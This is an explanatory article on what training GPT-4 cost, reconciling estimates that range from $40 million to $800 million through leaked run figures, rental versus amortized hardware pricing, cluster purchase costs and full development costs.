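# What GPT-4 cost to train: the estimates and how they are made

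## What is known about the GPT-4 training run

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it in March 2023. Training such a model means running thousands of specialised chips together for weeks or months. OpenAI has never published what this cost for GPT-4, but outside estimates range from about $40 million to about $800 million.

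The estimates differ mostly because they measure different things. The lowest and highest figures both come from *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which puts the cost at $40 million if one counts only energy and the value the hardware lost during training, and at $800 million if one counts the purchase of the hardware. The $63 million figure originated in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* (Patel and Wong, 2023), an article for the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis. Several of the estimates cover only the final training run, which Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI, defines as the run that directly produced the released version. These estimates exclude earlier experiments and failed attempts.

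| Figure | What it measures | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Hardware value used up in the final training run, plus energy | Cottier and colleagues |
| $63 million | Rent for the chips in the final training run, at an assumed hourly price | Patel and Wong |
| $78 million | Rent for the chips in the final training run, at historical cloud prices | Stanford's AI Index, 2024 |
| More than $100 million | Not defined | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive |
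| About $500 million | The investment needed to produce a model of this class | An independent estimate |
| About $800 million | Purchase of the whole cluster | Cottier and colleagues |

### What OpenAI has disclosed

Only one of these figures comes from inside the company, and it gives only a lower bound. On Thursday 13 April 2023, Altman spoke at Imagination in Action, an event at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023) and the AI news site The Decoder covered the event. Asked about speculation that GPT-4 had cost $100 million to train, Altman said it had cost more than that and did not elaborate, as Kundu reported in *Size doesn't matter for AI models, says OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*.

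The $100 million figure came from the questioner, and Altman said only that the cost was higher. Five days after the event, Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, gave the reported cost as $100 million flat. A year later, Meyer (2024), in *The cost of training AI could soon become too much to bear*, restored "more than" and rightly called Altman's statement vague. The statement sets a lower bound on a cost that Altman never defined, and which may have included staff and experiments as well as the final run. It therefore doesn't refute the estimates of $40 million and $63 million, which both measure something narrower, and it is equally consistent with $800 million.

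In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI declined to give the model's size, the hardware or the training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used in training), citing competition and safety. It did publish charts comparing GPT-4's performance with that of much smaller models, because its engineers had forecast some of GPT-4's results from models trained with a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the compute. But OpenAI scaled the horizontal axis so that GPT-4's compute equals 1, so the charts show each model's compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

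OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to the system card, the safety document at the back of the GPT-4 technical report. That date roughly fits SiliconANGLE's report that Altman told an audience at MIT that OpenAI had waited six months after training before releasing the model. The testing and improvement done in those months also cost money, but they were not part of the final training run.

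### The leaked figures

Everything more specific comes from a leak. Patel and Wong published their article on 10 July 2023. In its free opening Patel and Wong wrote that they had gathered their information from many sources, none of which they named there. The training figures sit behind a paywall, and most people who quote them have them at second hand. Details spread on Twitter and on the text-sharing site Pastebin within a day, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). A fuller version appeared in translation in Wall Street News' *GPT-4 "The Ultimate Revelation"* (2023). It contains four numbers from which one can reconstruct the run:

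- **Training compute:** about 2.15e25 FLOP. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a number with a decimal point, and 2.15e25 is shorthand for 2.15 × 10²⁵, or 21.5 trillion trillion.
- **Chips:** about 25,000 A100s. The A100 is an AI chip that Nvidia brought out in 2020.
- **Duration:** 90 to 100 days.
- **Utilization:** 32 to 36%. This is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run achieves.

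Utilization directly affects the cost of a training run. A chip in a large cluster spends much of its time waiting for data from memory or from other chips, so no run comes near the peak speed on the data sheet. Epoch AI's methods guide, *Estimation*, gives a usual range of 30 to 50% for large runs, which would place GPT-4 near the bottom. The leak attributes this partly to frequent failures, each of which forced OpenAI to restart from a saved copy of the model, and partly to the overhead of synchronizing so many chips. Patel and Wong also guessed that the cluster was made up of several smaller clusters with slow links between them.

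The account of failures is at least plausible. BLOOM is an open language model whose developers published their hardware records. According to figures that Cottier and colleagues collected, it was trained on 384 A100s at 48% utilization, with one or two failures a week. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 25,000 A100s would have 65 to 130 failures a week, or 9 to 19 a day.

Secondhand reports introduced errors into these numbers. The Wall Street News summary lists 18 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) for GPT-4, while the longer translation below it and The Decoder both list 1.8 trillion. Patel and Wong wrote of supercomputers worth over a hundred billion dollars, but the figure in the translation is over a trillion. Both errors are factors of ten. An error that large in the number of chips would make any cost estimate based on it badly wrong, so it is useful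 to check whether the four numbers are consistent.

### Counting the chip-hours

A chip-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour. Most cost estimates put a price on chip-hours, so this is the count that everything else hangs on. The simplest way to get it is to multiply chips by time:

- 25,000 chips × 90 days × 24 hours = 54 million chip-hours
- 25,000 chips × 100 days × 24 hours = 60 million chip-hours

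One can also start from the amount of arithmetic and ignore the size of the cluster and the length of the run. An A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI training. Multiply that by the utilization and you have the speed the chip actually managed. Divide the total FLOP by that speed to get chip-seconds, and by 3,600 to get chip-hours:

- at 36% utilization: 2.15e25 ÷ (312 trillion × 0.36) ÷ 3,600 = 53 million chip-hours
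- at 32% utilization: 2.15e25 ÷ (312 trillion × 0.32) ÷ 3,600 = 60 million chip-hours

The two ranges are nearly identical, so the leaked figures are consistent with each other. A copying error such as a misplaced zero in any of the four numbers would have made the ranges differ by a factor of ten.

The match shows only that the four numbers are consistent. One of them may have been calculated from the other three, and there is good reason to suspect that it was. The leak contains enough detail about the model for a third count, which needs no information about hardware. Epoch AI gives the rule that training takes about 6 FLOP for each parameter and each token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Two of the six are used to run the text forward through the model, and the other four to work backward and correct it. GPT-4 was reportedly a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token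 passes through only part of the network, so only the active parameters count. According to the leak, there were about 280 billion of these, and the training text was about 13 trillion tokens, including repeats. Multiplying 6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion gives 2.18e25 FLOP, which is within 2% of the leaked total.

At peak speed, 25,000 A100s perform 6.07e25 FLOP in 90 days and 6.74e25 FLOP in 100 days. 2.18e25 FLOP is 36% and 32% of those totals, which matches the leaked utilization range to the percentage point. Somebody at OpenAI may have measured utilization and found that range, but more likely somebody calculated it by dividing one leaked number by the others. In that case, the count from FLOP just reverses the count from chips and days, so the two had to agree.

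### Evidence from outside the leak

A strong check would require a source that does not depend on the leak. Few such sources exist, and they vary in quality.

The dates are the most certain part of the account. If training ended in August 2022 after 90 to 100 days, it began between late April and early June of that year. Cottier and colleagues' hardware table lists 21 September 2022 as the release date of the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100. OpenAI therefore finished the run before the H100 was on the market and probably used A100s, though the dates don't show whether it used 25,000 of them.

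Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in March 2024 that GPT-4 has about 1.8 trillion parameters (AIwire, 2024). Nvidia made the chips, so Huang was in a position to know, but the number had been public for eight months and he may simply have repeated it. He also said that training the model on a single GPU, the type of chip that includes the A100, would take a thousand years. That figure is too rough to check other estimates against, since 54 to 60 million chip-hours come to more than 6,000 years on one A100.

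The parameter count was circulating before the SemiAnalysis article. In June 2023 George Hotz, the founder of a self-driving startup, described GPT-4 as eight experts of 220 billion parameters each, or 1.76 trillion in all. In the leak, GPT-4 has sixteen experts of about 111 billion each, which gives nearly the same total. The Decoder quoted a reply to Hotz's claim from Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the AI software library PyTorch, who "might have heard the same" and guessed that people passed such information around but didn't want to say it aloud. His reply makes the rumour more credible, but it also suggests how several people could end up repeating one source, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

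Inflection, a competitor of OpenAI, stated that it had trained its Inflection-2.5 model with 40% of the compute of GPT-4. It gave no absolute number, but it had reported 1.0e25 FLOP for the model's predecessor, and Epoch AI assumes that the newer model used at least as much. If so, GPT-4 took 2.5e25 FLOP or more, which is roughly in line with other estimates. It is unclear how Inflection knew GPT-4's compute, and it may well have relied on the same leak as everybody else.

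### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, 2.1e25 FLOP, is close to the leaked 2.15e25 because it relies on the same leaked information, though people often cite it as independent. Epoch calculated it from the hardware and the length of the run. The GPT-4 entry in its database of *Compute-intensive models* lists 25,000 A100s, and Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, a later piece for the institute, uses a duration of 90 to 100 days. Both match the leaked values. Epoch's researchers credit the size of the training text to "online sources such as Semianalysis" and note that OpenAI has not verified it. In the guide to its methods, Epoch describes the evidence on duration and hardware as secondhand reporting.

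Epoch adds an estimate of how far off the number might be. The entry in *Compute-intensive models* gives a 90% interval of 8.2e24 to 4.4e25 FLOP, meaning that Epoch's researchers think it 90% likely that the true value lies in that range. At 34% utilization, the middle of the leaked range, the interval is equivalent to about 21 million to 115 million A100-hours. Cottier and colleagues allow for a similar error, treating chip-hours for models in general as accurate to within a factor of three.

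The leaked range of 54 to 60 million chip-hours is far narrower than that because it reflects only the rounding in the leak, not the chance that Patel and Wong's sources were wrong.

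## Putting a price on the chip-hours

The easiest way to price a chip-hour is to use the rental price. Cloud providers such as Microsoft's Azure rent out AI chips by the hour, and the price includes the server, the network, the electricity and the provider's profit. Multiplying that price by the 54 to 60 million chip-hours of the GPT-4 run gives the cloud-price cost. The other way is to work out what the run cost the chips' owner, which is mostly the value the hardware lost during the run. For GPT-4, this amortized cost is about half the cloud-price cost.

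### Rent at an assumed price

In the translation that Wall Street News published, Patel and Wong estimated that the run cost about $63 million if OpenAI rented A100s for about $1 per chip-hour. Their own inputs imply 53 to 60 million chip-hours, which would cost $53 to $60 million at $1 an hour. A total of $63 million would require a 105-day run or utilization of only 30%, both just outside the leaked ranges. Perhaps "about $1" meant $1.10. This small mismatch is a lesser weakness than the price itself, which is a round number that Patel and Wong assumed.

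They also calculated that the same training would cost only about $21.5 million in mid-2023, using 8,192 H100s for 55 days at $2 per chip-hour. The arithmetic is right, since 10.8 million chip-hours at $2 each come to $21.6 million. This is the cost of repeating the run a year later on newer chips, not what OpenAI spent.

Patel and Wong's estimate for repeating the run on H100s also looks optimistic. The H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, about 3.2 times that of the A100, according to the *2025 AI Index report* from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. To perform 2.15e25 FLOP in 10.8 million hours, the H100s would need 56% utilization. At 34%, the middle of the leaked range for GPT-4, the repeat would cost about $36 million. Patel and Wong may have expected a smaller cluster to waste less time, or they may have assumed lower-precision arithmetic,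 which the H100 performs faster.

### Rent at historical prices

For Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024*, Ben Cottier and Robi Rahman of Epoch AI looked up a price for the chip-hours instead of assuming one. They estimated that GPT-4 cost $78,352,034 to train, adjusted for inflation. The eight digits come from the multiplication and don't show how precisely the cost is known.

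They chose the hourly price for each model in three steps:

1. Pick the cloud provider that the developer most likely used. For OpenAI this was Azure, because of its partnership with Microsoft.
2. Estimate when the developer obtained the chips, by taking the model's publication date and subtracting the training time and a further two months.
3. Find the published price nearest to that date, at the rate for customers who commit to renting for three years.

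Where a price was missing, they used the closest substitute, such as another provider's price for the same chip.

The second step assumes that a developer publishes a model soon after training it, which was not the case for GPT-4. As a result, it puts the start of the rental in October 2022, about two months after training had ended. This probably changed the result very little, because Cottier and colleagues describe the prices in their database as sparse and stable over time.

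Dividing $78.35 million by 54 to 60 million chip-hours implies a price of $1.31 to $1.45 per chip-hour, or about $1.40. Azure's own prices support this. Holori's *Azure standard nd96asr Price*, a page on a cloud-price tracking site, listed these rates in April 2026 for a machine with eight A100s. The last column applies each rate to 57 million chip-hours, the middle of the leaked range.

| Terms | Per machine-hour | Per chip-hour | Cost of the GPT-4 run |
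|---|---|---|---|
| On demand | $27.20 | $3.40 | $194 million |
| Reserved for one year | $18.83 | $2.35 | $134 million |
| Reserved for three years | $10.88 | $1.36 | $78 million |
| Spot (spare capacity that Azure can take back) | $5.98 | $0.75 | $43 million |

These prices date from almost four years after the run, but the on-demand rate seems to have been steady. The Next Platform, a trade publication, gave the same $27.197 an hour before Microsoft had priced its H100 machines.

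So the run costs between $43 million and $194 million for the same number of chip-hours, depending on the contract. Cottier and colleagues defend using the three-year rate. They asked several cloud providers for quotes and found that large customers can negotiate prices well below the published ones, so they concluded that the three-year rate was closest to what a developer would be offered, even for a shorter rental.

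A published three-year rate requires the customer to pay for all three years. *Report on Frontier Model Training* objects to most estimates based on rent because the commitments behind the prices continue after the model is finished, and effectively last as long as the hardware does. For GPT-4, a customer who reserved 25,000 A100s for three years at $1.36 per chip-hour would owe about $890 million and use less than a tenth of that on the training run. The $78 million is a fair share of such a contract only if the customer has other work for the chips in the remaining 33 months.

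Reports from 2024 give some evidence of what OpenAI actually paid. Data Center Dynamics' *OpenAI training and inference costs could reach $7bn for 2024* relays a report that Microsoft charged the company about $1.30 an hour per A100 "server". The word almost certainly means a single chip here, since a server normally holds eight and $1.30 would be far too low a price for that many. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about AI, quoted a passage from the original report in The Information, which said that OpenAI was renting the equivalent of 350,000 A100 chips at a cost of $4 billion. That fits the single-chip reading, because 350,000 chips at $1.30 an hour cost $3.99 billion a year. If OpenAI had the same rate in 2022, the GPT-4 run cost it $70 to $78 million. That makes the AI Index's implied price more believable than $1, but the rate may well have been different two years earlier.

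The 2025 edition of the AI Index gives $79 million for GPT-4. Stanford HAI adjusts these figures for inflation, which may account for the small rise. The contents list for the research chapter of the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) shows no training-cost section, so $79 million appears to be the latest figure in the series.

### The value that the hardware lost

The $40 million estimate comes from the same research group as the $78 million estimate and uses largely the same data. Cottier and colleagues kept the same number of chip-hours but replaced the rental price with an estimate of the owner's costs. A cluster is still worth something after a training run, so they charged the run only for the value the hardware lost during it.

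They assumed that AI hardware loses value at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so after one year a chip is worth 1 ÷ 10^0.14 of its earlier value, or 72%. The rate comes from the pace at which newer chips offer more computing per dollar: if a buyer can get 1.38 times as much for the same money each year, an old chip has to become cheaper to compete. With this rate, the calculation has two steps:

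- value per chip at the start of training = purchase cost per chip ÷ 10^(0.14 × years since the chip became available)
- amortized cost = value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.14 × ln 10

Dividing by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, converts chip-hours to chip-years. The last term, 0.14 × ln 10 = 0.322, is the yearly rate at which the chips are losing value when training begins.

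The purchase cost starts from $15,000, the price of an A100 in 2020. Cottier and colleagues multiplied it by 1.66 to cover the rest of the server, a factor they got by comparing the price of Nvidia's eight-chip server with that of eight separate chips. They multiplied again by 1.23 for the network between servers, which accounts for about 19% of a cluster's cost in an Nvidia reference design. They counted the chip as available 90 days after its launch in May 2020, to allow for delivery. GPT-4's training probably began about 1.75 years after that, in mid-May 2022.

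With these inputs one can rebuild the hardware part of the estimate:

- $15,000 × 1.66 × 1.23 = $30,630 per chip when new
- $30,630 ÷ 10^(0.14 × 1.75) = $17,420 per chip at the start of training
- 57 million chip-hours ÷ 8,760 = 6,507 chip-years
- $17,420 × 6,507 × 0.322 = $36.5 million

The second formula assumes that the value falls in a straight line, although it actually falls along a curve. Cottier and colleagues chose this formula because it needs only chip-hours, which outsiders can estimate more reliably than the number of chips or the length of the run. For a run of about 95 days, the shortcut adds only about $1.5 million.

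Electricity makes up most of the remaining gap to $40 million. The formula is:

- energy cost = electricity price × rated power per chip × share of rated power actually drawn × data-center overhead × chip-hours

Cottier and colleagues estimate that Nvidia chips draw 75% of their rated power, and they multiply energy use by 1.1 to cover cooling and power distribution at a company like Microsoft. They do not give the rated power of an A100 server or the electricity price. If we assume 0.8 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server, and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, roughly what American industry paid at the time, the run used 38 million kilowatt-hours of electricity, which cost $3 million. Hardware and energy then add up to $39.5 million, which rounds to the published figure. Epoch AI still lists GPT-4 at $40 million in its table of training costs.

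### Why rent comes out higher

Dividing $40 million by 57 million chip-hours gives about 70 cents an hour, half the $1.40 implied by the AI Index. A gap of this size is typical. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, a summary of their paper, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) put cloud prices at around twice the amortized cost on average. They think the cloud figures are too high for most leading models, because large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements instead of paying the published price.

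That is a good reason to distrust published rents, but the amortized figure leaves out data-center construction, maintenance and operating staff, all of which a cloud provider has to recover from its customers. It also leaves out the cost of chips standing idle between jobs. The run's full cost to an owner would therefore be somewhat above $40 million, even before adding experiments or research salaries.

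OpenAI also probably didn't own the chips it used to train GPT-4. Microsoft owned the data centers that OpenAI used for training in 2024, according to Epoch AI, and the same was very likely true in 2022. If so, the $40 million approximates Microsoft's cost, and OpenAI's cost was whatever Microsoft charged, which could have been much higher or lower.

Court documents from Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman show that OpenAI once paid Microsoft far less than the list price for computing. PC Gamer's *Microsoft might be all-in on OpenAI now* describes a 2016 agreement under which OpenAI paid $0.24 per chip-hour when the list price was $1.15. OpenAI got $60 million of computing for $10 million, and Microsoft expected to lose $15 million on the deal over three years. The documents don't establish the price for GPT-4, which came years later, after Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI. But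 an investor has reasons to depart from the market price when it sells to a company it partly funds.

### A ranking that depends on the method

The choice between rent and ownership can also change which model looks more expensive. Google released Gemini Ultra in December 2023, nine months after GPT-4. The 2024 AI Index puts its cost at $191 million by cloud price, well over twice as much as GPT-4, but its amortized cost is $30 million, a quarter less than GPT-4. The ranking of Llama 3.1-405B, which Meta released in 2024, also changes with the method. The cloud prices below are from the 2025 AI Index.

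| Model | Training compute (Epoch AI) | Cloud-price cost (Stanford HAI) | Amortized cost (Epoch AI) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1e25 FLOP | $79 million | $40 million | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8e25 FLOP | $170 million | $50 million | 3.4 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5.0e25 FLOP | $192 million | $30 million | 6.4 |

Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much arithmetic as GPT-4, so most people would expect the cloud-price ranking. The amortized ranking differs because Google trained Gemini Ultra on TPUs, AI chips that it designs and rents out but doesn't sell. The price of OpenAI's A100s included Nvidia's markup. Google paid no such markup on its TPUs, but the rent it charges customers for them includes a markup of its own.

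Nobody can buy a TPU, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what one costs Google. For the TPU v4, the generation used for Gemini Ultra, they calculated a manufacturing cost of about $2,200 and a price of about $12,100 for an Nvidia-style chip of equal performance. They considered the first too low and the second too high, so they used the geometric mean, about $5,200. The reversal depends on that choice, because at $12,100 per chip the hardware part of Gemini Ultra's cost would more than double and the model would again be more expensive than GPT-4.

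### How far off the $40 million could be

Cottier and colleagues estimated the error by giving each input a range of plausible values, drawing from those ranges many times and recalculating the cost. For models trained on chips like the A100, 90% of the results fell between 0.3 and 4 times the central estimate, or $12 million to $160 million for GPT-4. The number of chip-hours contributes most to the spread, followed by the price of the chip, which they consider accurate to within a factor of two. Both the $63 million and the $78 million figures fall within the interval.

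Varying the assumed rate at which hardware loses value from 0.10 to 0.18 orders of magnitude a year changed the estimated costs by only -15% to +10% on average. Faster loss makes the hardware cheaper by the time training starts, but training then uses up a larger share of its remaining value, so the two effects partly cancel.

Actual prices may have fallen more slowly than the formula assumes. The same paper lists the A100 at $12,500 in 2022, while the formula values the bare chip at about $8,500 when GPT-4's training began. Starting from $12,500 and keeping the 0.14 rate raises the hardware cost from $36.5 million to about $54 million. Also slowing the rate to match the drop from $15,000 to $12,500 in two years lowers the cost to about $15 million. Two listed prices are weak evidence for either figure, but they show that the estimate depends on how fast chips are assumed to lose value as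 well as on their starting price.

The best test is to compare the methods with what developers reported spending, and Cottier and colleagues found only two usable cases:

| Model | Reported cost | Cloud-price estimate | Amortized estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | about $1.2 million | $2.0 million | $0.8 million |
| OPT-175B | $1.98 million | $1.5 million | $0.7 million |

The BLOOM project cost about $3 million, including smaller models and experiments. The final run used 37% of the project's energy, so Cottier and colleagues assigned it 37% of the cost. Their amortized estimate is closer to that figure than their cloud estimate. For OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to reproduce OpenAI's earlier GPT-3, the developers logged 793.5 hours of training at $2,500 an hour. Against that total, the cloud estimate is 25% too low and the amortized estimate is 65% too low. The cloud estimate would be expected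 to fit better if the $2,500 rate was itself based on a rental price.

The amortized method gave too low a figure both times. If it was too low by the same proportions for GPT-4, the $40 million estimate would rise to between $60 million and $113 million. Two models are weak evidence for this correction, particularly since the GPT-4 run used about 50 times as many chip-hours as BLOOM's, and a customer of that size may have paid quite different prices.

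## Deciding what else counts as cost

The estimates so far cover only the chips' time in the final training run. Before that run, somebody had to buy the cluster, and OpenAI had to pay for earlier experiments and for the people who designed the model. Including these costs changes the total more than any choice of hourly price does.

### The purchase of the cluster

The $800 million figure is the acquisition cost, or the full price of buying the cluster. Cottier and colleagues multiplied the number of chips by the price per chip, including its share of the server and network. At the $30,630 per A100 worked out earlier, 25,000 chips cost $766 million, which rounds to the published figure. The acquisition cost is twenty times their $40 million estimate because the training run lasted only about three months and used up about 5% of the hardware's value when new.

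They consider such figures accurate to within a factor of two, which gives a range of $400 million to $1.6 billion. They also used the earliest price they could find for each chip. The same cluster would cost about $640 million at $12,500 per A100, the price they list for 2022.

Yafah Edelman's *Report on Frontier Model Training* puts the cost of GPT-4 at about half a billion dollars. Edelman counts the price of all the hardware plus what the company spent on power, salaries and other operations while it designed and trained the model. The main evidence is a leak about OpenAI's finances. Futurism relays Fortune's breakdown of the company's 2022 expenses: $416.5 million for computing and data, $89.3 million for staff, and $38.8 million for other operations. Edelman set aside the last item, and the other two total $506 million. The Information later reported a loss of $540 million for the year,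 according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Reportedly Lost $540 Million Developing ChatGPT in 2022*, so the scale of the spending is fairly well supported.

The leak is weaker evidence for the cost of GPT-4. Edelman acknowledges that the expenses cover the whole company, which was also developing ChatGPT and serving customers that year. The expenses also don't fit Edelman's definition well. OpenAI probably used Microsoft's hardware, in which case most of the $416 million was a year's rent rather than the price of a cluster.

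Edelman checked the figure by estimating the hardware cost separately, and got about $500 million for the cluster alone. A year's staff costs would bring the total to about $600 million, so the two calculations agree only roughly.

Both hardware estimates start from 25,000 A100s at $15,000 each, or $375 million for the bare chips. They differ in what they add to each chip:

| | Cottier and colleagues | Edelman |
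|---|---|---|
| Price of an A100 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Rest of the server | × 1.66 | × 1.16 |
| Network between servers | × 1.23 | × 1.25 |
| Total per chip | $30,630 | $21,750 |
| Total for 25,000 chips | $766 million | $544 million |

The network factors are nearly the same, so almost the whole gap comes from the server. Cottier and colleagues based their factor on the price of a complete Nvidia server, so it includes whatever Nvidia charges for assembly. Edelman started from a cost breakdown of an H100 server and removed Nvidia's markup, which a buyer of the complete server would pay.

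Edelman's factor is therefore probably too low, but 1.66 may be too high. Cottier and colleagues note that large clusters tend to use a more customizable type of server, for which they found few prices. They also note that one cost breakdown of the H100 server implies a factor of about 1.4. With that factor, the GPT-4 cluster would cost about $650 million.

Edelman charges the whole cluster to one model even if the developer rents it. The report compares the multi-year contracts that come with low hourly prices to mortgages. After an ordinary rental, the owner gets back something that has kept most of its value, but by the end of a long chip contract the hardware has lost much of its value and the customer has in effect paid for it. Azure, for example, would charge $890 million for 25,000 A100s over three years, which is more than it would cost to buy them.

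One reader of Edelman's report replied that the chips can do other work once the model is finished. Suppose OpenAI bought the bare chips for $375 million and used them for six months of testing, three of training and nine of serving customers. Then only half the price, about $188 million, counts toward making GPT-4. The chips might have some resale value even after those 18 months. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues assume, hardware is still worth 38% of its original price after three years.

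Edelman answered that resale value is hard to predict because it depends on whether AI turns out to be profitable, and admitted being unsure about the choice. The disagreement is mostly about what the estimate is for. Edelman wanted to know how much capital a developer needs to produce a model like GPT-4, and the developer has to raise that money whatever the chips are worth later. Someone who wants to know how much value GPT-4 itself used up should subtract the chips' remaining value. Cottier and colleagues make the same distinction. They recommend acquisition cost for questions about barriers to entry and financial risk, and amortized cost for the economics of training and running models over a longer period.

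### The whole development effort

Development cost falls between the cost of the final run and the cost of buying the cluster. It includes only the hardware value used up in developing the model, but it covers experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning as well as the final run, plus the pay of research staff. Cottier and colleagues estimated it for four models, including GPT-4.

They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. OpenAI has not published this ratio for GPT-4, so they inferred it from other cases:

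- **GPT-3:** OpenAI's smaller versions of the model alone bring the ratio to at least 1.14. Failures and other experiments would raise it.
- **BLOOM:** about 63% of the compute went into smaller models, which implies a ratio of about 2.7.
- **OPT-175B:** Meta's developers put the total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- **Meta's AI systems in general:** one published estimate has one part experimentation to two parts training, a ratio of 1.5.

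The upper limit of 4 is a judgement that a developer might need several large experiments before the final run.

Cottier and colleagues estimated that the amortized hardware for all of GPT-4's development cost $90 million. Multiplying the $36.5 million hardware cost of the final training run by 2.2 gives $80 million, which is reasonably close.

The estimate of staff costs starts from the 284 contributors OpenAI listed for GPT-4. It assumes that each spent between 5% and 80% of a full-time job on the model, with a median of 20%, and cost between $210,000 and $690,000 a year including equity, with a median of $330,000. At the medians, the 284 people amount to 57 full-time employees costing about $19 million a year. Both ranges extend further above the median than below it, so the average cost would be somewhat higher. The last step is to multiply the annual cost by the time from the first experiments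 to publication.

Hardware made up 47 to 64% of development cost across the four models, so $90 million of hardware implies a total of about $140 million to $190 million for GPT-4. Staff made up 29 to 49%, or roughly $40 million to $90 million for GPT-4. The 49% figure is for Gemini Ultra, which had 941 contributors and cheap chips, so GPT-4 was probably below the top of both ranges. The leaked accounts also suggest this, since a $90 million staff cost would equal OpenAI's entire staff bill for 2022. That comparison is rough, because development lasted longer than a year and the leaked bill may not count equity in the same way.

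Equity is a large part of the uncertainty. Excluding it lowers the staff share to 19 to 33% across the four models. Cottier and colleagues warn that their pay figures may be especially unreliable for young companies, such as OpenAI in its earlier years, because such companies' equity is hard to value.

Newer evidence suggests the ratio of 2.2 could be too low. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares what three companies spent on research computing with the estimated cost of the final runs for their released models. The final runs accounted for 22.6% of the spending at MiniMax, 12.3% at Z.ai, and 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024. MiniMax and Z.ai are Chinese developers that disclosed their spending before going public. These shares imply total spending was about 4 to 10 times the cost of the final runs.

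But the two sets of ratios measure different things. Denain and Wu count everything a company spends on research computing, including basic research and models it never releases, and much of that doesn't belong to any one product. They also measure money, while the 2.2 figure is for compute, and experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs. OpenAI's leaked accounts for 2022 are still consistent with the newer ratios. A final run costing $78 million would be 19% of the $416 million spent on computing and data that year, although that sum also covers serving customers.

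Even development cost, as Cottier and colleagues count it, excludes data-center buildings, the people who operate them, interest on money borrowed to buy hardware, and the purchase of training data. Edelman considered data too small to matter, having found one plausible expense of only $200,000 and no sign that OpenAI paid for large licences before it trained GPT-4. Buildings and interest are probably bigger omissions, since a cluster worth hundreds of millions of dollars has to be housed and financed.

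### What Altman may have meant

Altman's figure of "more than" $100 million is higher than the central estimates for the final run. There are at least three possible explanations.

He may have meant development cost. A total of $140 million to $190 million fits his remark without unusual assumptions, and a chief executive asked what a model cost could easily have the whole project in mind. But nothing he said indicates that he meant the whole project, and the total is an estimate that rests partly on the leak.

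He may also have meant the final run, with OpenAI paying a higher rental price than the estimates assume. For 57 million chip-hours to cost $100 million, OpenAI would have had to pay $1.75 per chip-hour. Azure's published rates for shorter commitments are well above that, at $2.35 for one year and $3.40 on demand. But the reported price of $1.30 in 2024 and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI both suggest that OpenAI paid less. Alternatively, the run may have used more chip-hours than estimated. The top of Epoch AI's interval is 115 million chip-hours, which would cost about $160 million even at $1.40 each.

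The third possibility is that $100 million was just a round number. The questioner supplied it, and Altman could agree that training cost more without having an exact definition of cost in mind. If so, we can infer little from his remark beyond the rough scale.

The evidence is consistent with all three readings. Development cost is the most natural one because it requires the fewest assumptions, but neither Altman nor OpenAI has confirmed it. Altman did not say that "more than $100 million" was a measured cost of the final run.

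### Two cases where the definition matters

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that became known for costing only $5.6 million to train. In the model's technical report, DeepSeek (2024) multiplied 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. DeepSeek states that this covers only the official training of the model and leaves out earlier research and experiments on its design, algorithms and data. The figure also leaves out research staff and the purchase of hardware.

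Writers often compare DeepSeek's figure with one for GPT-4 that may cover much more. *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, compares it with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4. *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares it with about $100 million, but gives that as the cost of GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. If the $100 million figure comes from Altman, it may include the experiments that DeepSeek left out.

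The GPT-4 estimate most comparable to DeepSeek's figure is the $78 million rental estimate, which is 14 times as high. Most of the gap exists because DeepSeek-V3 took less computation to train. It has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives 3.3e24 FLOP, between a sixth and a seventh of the leaked total for GPT-4. Each operation also cost DeepSeek about half as much, on chips that were a generation newer. DeepSeek-V3 was much cheaper to train, but how much cheaper it was to develop is unknown because neither company has published its development costs.

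The second case is California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which the Legislature passed in August 2024 but the governor vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and to be able to shut the models down. The bill covered a newly trained model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, based on the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Spending on staff, earlier experiments and chips therefore didn't count towards the threshold, and private discounts didn't lower the calculated cost.

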